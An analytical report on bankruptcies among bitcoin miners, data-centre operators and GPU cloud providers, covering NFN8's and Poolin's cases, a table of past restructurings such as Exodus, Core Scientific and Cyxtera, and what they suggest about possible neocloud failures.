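NFN8's case shows how little money a small company may have during bankruptcy. The court first approved a $750,000 draw on its debtor-in-possession (DIP) loan, of which $437,500 remained after fees. One Texas county claimed $521,786 in property taxes, with a lien on the Texas assets. The lender had to advance no more than about $1.35 million in total unless an acceptable buyer appeared. NFN8 asked for a sale hearing by mid-April. Its chief executive had no say in the sale because he was connected to a possible buyer.

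Poolin, once the world's largest bitcoin-mining pool, filed for bankruptcy in New Jersey in July 2026. Bondoro's *Case Summary* (2026) reports that it owed about $163.7 million to some 11,700 account holders, whose withdrawals it had frozen in 2022. It had borrowed against their coins and put part of the money into two mining sites in west Texas.

A lender's cushion can disappear quickly even when the collateral is easy to sell. In the summer of 2022 Poolin borrowed about $213 million against coins worth $355.8 million, or 1.67 times the loan. By November it owed about $260 million against coins worth about $265 million, and the lender sold the coins.

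An investor made an opening bid of $52 million for the two Texas sites. The offer depended on about 54 megawatts of firm power at one site and a way to obtain 176 megawatts at the other by the end of 2028. The group had once expected more than 600 megawatts across both sites and ordered enough machines to use it, but initially received 100 megawatts. A sister company of Poolin holds both sites, one of them only under an agreement to use the land. The account holders' claims are against Poolin, whose main assets are debts owed by its affiliates and about $1.2 million in cash, so the account holders would probably share in the sale proceeds only through those debts.

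### Whether any GPU cloud has failed

As of early December 2026, no large GPU cloud is known to have entered insolvency proceedings. Small private ones may have closed unnoticed, since a company with a few hundred GPUs can sell them, settle with its lender and shut down.

Many people expect failures among young cloud providers, or neoclouds. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asked in October how many the market could support. *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026), in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, repeated the forecast that most would struggle to stay independent. This doesn't mean most will default, because a neocloud also loses its independence if a larger company buys it at a good price.

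Feeley quotes Elon Musk as predicting "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds, because lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial income from other businesses. Musk's SpaceX competes with neoclouds and might buy their assets cheaply. But demand for CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan in December showed that lenders would still finance a neocloud with a strong enough customer. Smaller neoclouds without such a customer are more likely to reach bankruptcy court first.

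### What separated good outcomes from bad

| Company and filing | Who took over | Creditors | Old shareholders | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exodus, 2001 | Cable & Wireless, for about $850 million | Cash price was about 13% of debts | Nothing | New owner's US arm failed in 2003 |
| Cable & Wireless's US arm, 2003 | Savvis, for $155 million and some liabilities | Shared a small sale price | Parent lost the business | CenturyLink bought Savvis in 2011 |
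| Internap, 2020 | Its lenders | Half the loan became shares | Lost control | Filed again in 2023 |
| Compute North, 2022 | Its lender, at two sites | That lender probably recovered in full | Nothing | Marathon bought the two sites in 2024 |
| Core Scientific, 2022 | Noteholders and old shareholders | Full recovery at the plan's value for most | About a third of shares, plus warrants | Became an AI landlord |
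| Cyxtera, 2023 | Brookfield, for $775 million | Lenders roughly 60% | Nothing | Part of a larger operator |

Creditors did best where the company controlled sites with working power connections. Generate's two sites, which were already running, sold for about $460,000 a megawatt. The opening bid for Poolin's sites, where most of the power capacity was still only planned, was about $230,000 a megawatt. At Core Scientific, four contractors with liens on unfinished sites settled claims of about $80 million for about $39 million in cash and notes, although part of the gap reflected disputes over how much the company owed.

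Companies that leased most of their buildings had less to offer creditors. Core Scientific owned several of its sites and held others on long leases with cheap options to buy, so its creditors and shareholders benefited when power became scarce. Cyxtera leased most of its buildings, and its landlords kept much of that benefit. A neocloud would probably be more like Cyxtera, unless its rents were well below the market.

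Core Scientific's result depended largely on timing. If the court had finished the case in spring 2023, the noteholders might have taken nearly everything. The company was able to wait because it could borrow against unpledged land and its mines began producing spare cash again. A higher bitcoin price immediately raised the earnings of old mining machines. A neocloud's GPUs could likewise gain from higher rents, as H100s did in early 2026, but its lenders would lose money on a long case if rents kept falling.

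A low purchase price or a smaller debt was not enough to protect the next owners. Cable & Wireless bought while demand was still falling, and Internap's business remained weak after its loan was halved. Savvis bought the same sites as Cable & Wireless for much less, and demand then grew for years.

Core Scientific now has more than three times the debt it had when it filed for bankruptcy. Interest on its $3.3 billion of notes is about $256 million a year, which the expected $850 million a year from CoreWeave would easily cover. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, CoreWeave would have 210 days to decide which of Core Scientific's buildings to keep, assuming the court treated the agreements as leases. Core Scientific would then need to find new tenants for the others in a market where a large neocloud had just failed.
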